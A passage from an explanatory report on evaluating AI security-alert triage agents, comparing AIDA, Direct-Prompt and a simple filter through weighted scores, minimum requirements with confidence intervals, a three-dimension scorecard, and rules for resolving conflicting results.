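| Two-type filter | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Direct-Prompt | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Never alert | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| AIDA | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.59 |

A monitor that never raises an alert scores higher than AIDA. The ranking depends on the weights, and AIDA overtakes Direct-Prompt once catching attacks counts for about 56% of the total score. But an evaluator can't tell from the data whether 56% is too much or too little. A total score is easier to defend when its weights are based on real losses, such as hours of work.

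Averages can also hide a failure. Uetz and colleagues combine six measures into one score to give a quick impression, and also report each measure separately. On one data set, their method did worse than a system with no skill on the measure of how well risk scores match reality, but its combined score was still clearly positive.

#### Minimum requirements

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* keeps three dimensions separate for this reason:

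- **Quality**: whether the result is correct, complete and supported by evidence.
- **Suitability**: whether the agent followed its instructions and the required process.
- **Efficiency**: whether the result justifies the time, the computing cost and the human review it needs.

The method also gives each fault one of four severity levels. A catastrophic fault stops automated processing, and a critical one requires a person to review the result before anyone relies on it. Marginal faults get periodic spot checks, and negligible ones need no human attention. Good results elsewhere can't make up for a catastrophic or critical fault.

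The paper's own test shows how a strict requirement can go wrong. In 220 runs of an auditing system, the monitors reported 243 critical faults, 220 of them from a single check. The paper acknowledges that this check failed in every run because the simulator had counted stray files as documents. A rule that rejected any run with a critical fault would have rejected all 220 runs because of a mistake in the test. An evaluator should confirm that a fault is real before rejecting a system for it.

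Minimum requirements also have to allow for chance. Suppose a security team accepts missing at most 5% of attack alerts. AIDA's miss rate of 3.1% is below that limit, but the interval runs from 1.5% to 6.3%. *NeutronGym* uses the upper end of the interval when it has to rule out a rate above a set limit, and AIDA would fail by that standard. At the same miss rate, it would take roughly 500 independent attack alerts to bring the upper end below 5%.

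#### A side-by-side scorecard

A scorecard lists the results without adding them up. It leaves out the least information, but it doesn't determine which system to choose, and people can emphasise whichever row favours the system they already prefer. A sensible way to combine the methods is to set a few minimum requirements before the test, use the scorecard to compare the systems that meet them, and calculate any total only in hours or money.

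This scorecard uses the three dimensions. The limits of 5% for missed alerts and 20% for alert load are examples:

| Dimension | Measure | Direct-Prompt | AIDA | Two-type filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Attack alerts missed (limit 5%) | 40.4%: fails | 3.1%: unproven | 2.2%: unproven, chosen with labels in view |
| Quality | Attack stages with an alert, of 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Quality | Result on a second recording | Not reported | F1 0.927 | Not tested |
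| Quality | Claims supported by evidence | Not measured | Not measured | Makes none |
| Suitability | Attack alerts decided with no records found | 55 of 225 | 0 of 225 | Doesn't search |
| Suitability | More successful searches before dismissing than before escalating | No | Yes | Doesn't search |
| Efficiency | Alert load (limit 20%) | 10.8%: passes | 18.4%: unproven | 17.6%: passes |
| Efficiency | Computing cost per alert | $0.016 | $0.109 | Almost nothing |
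| Efficiency | Lead time | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Efficiency | Analysts' time saved | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

AIDA's alert load is "unproven" because the upper end of its interval is 20.7%. The most surprising row is attack stages, where AIDA and Direct-Prompt tie despite the large gap in F1. The tie is weak evidence because two of the four stages have only two or three alerts, but it is a good reason to measure lead time next.

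These results justify testing AIDA alongside analysts and comparing it with the severity ranking, but not letting it close alerts on its own.

Results will often conflict like this, so it helps to agree beforehand on what to do:

| Conflict | Rule |
|---|---|
| The agent beats other agents but not a simple filter | Use the filter, or test both on cases where the type of alert doesn't give away the answer. |
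| One agent is better per alert, but not per attack | Go by the unit that analysts act on. |
| The average is good, but a minimum requirement fails | Reject the system, after confirming that the fault is real. |
| The result meets a requirement, but its interval doesn't | Collect more cases. Until then, have people check the dismissals. |
| Verdicts are good, but the investigations are poor | Don't let the agent close alerts. Remove any giveaways from the cases and test again. |
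| Scores are high on the data that inspired the design and lower on new data | Use the new data for decisions. |
| Graders like the reports, but analysts do no better with them | Go by the analysts' results, if the trial was large enough to detect a useful gain. |
| Two systems differ by less than chance could explain | Choose the cheaper one, unless a worthwhile difference is still plausible. |
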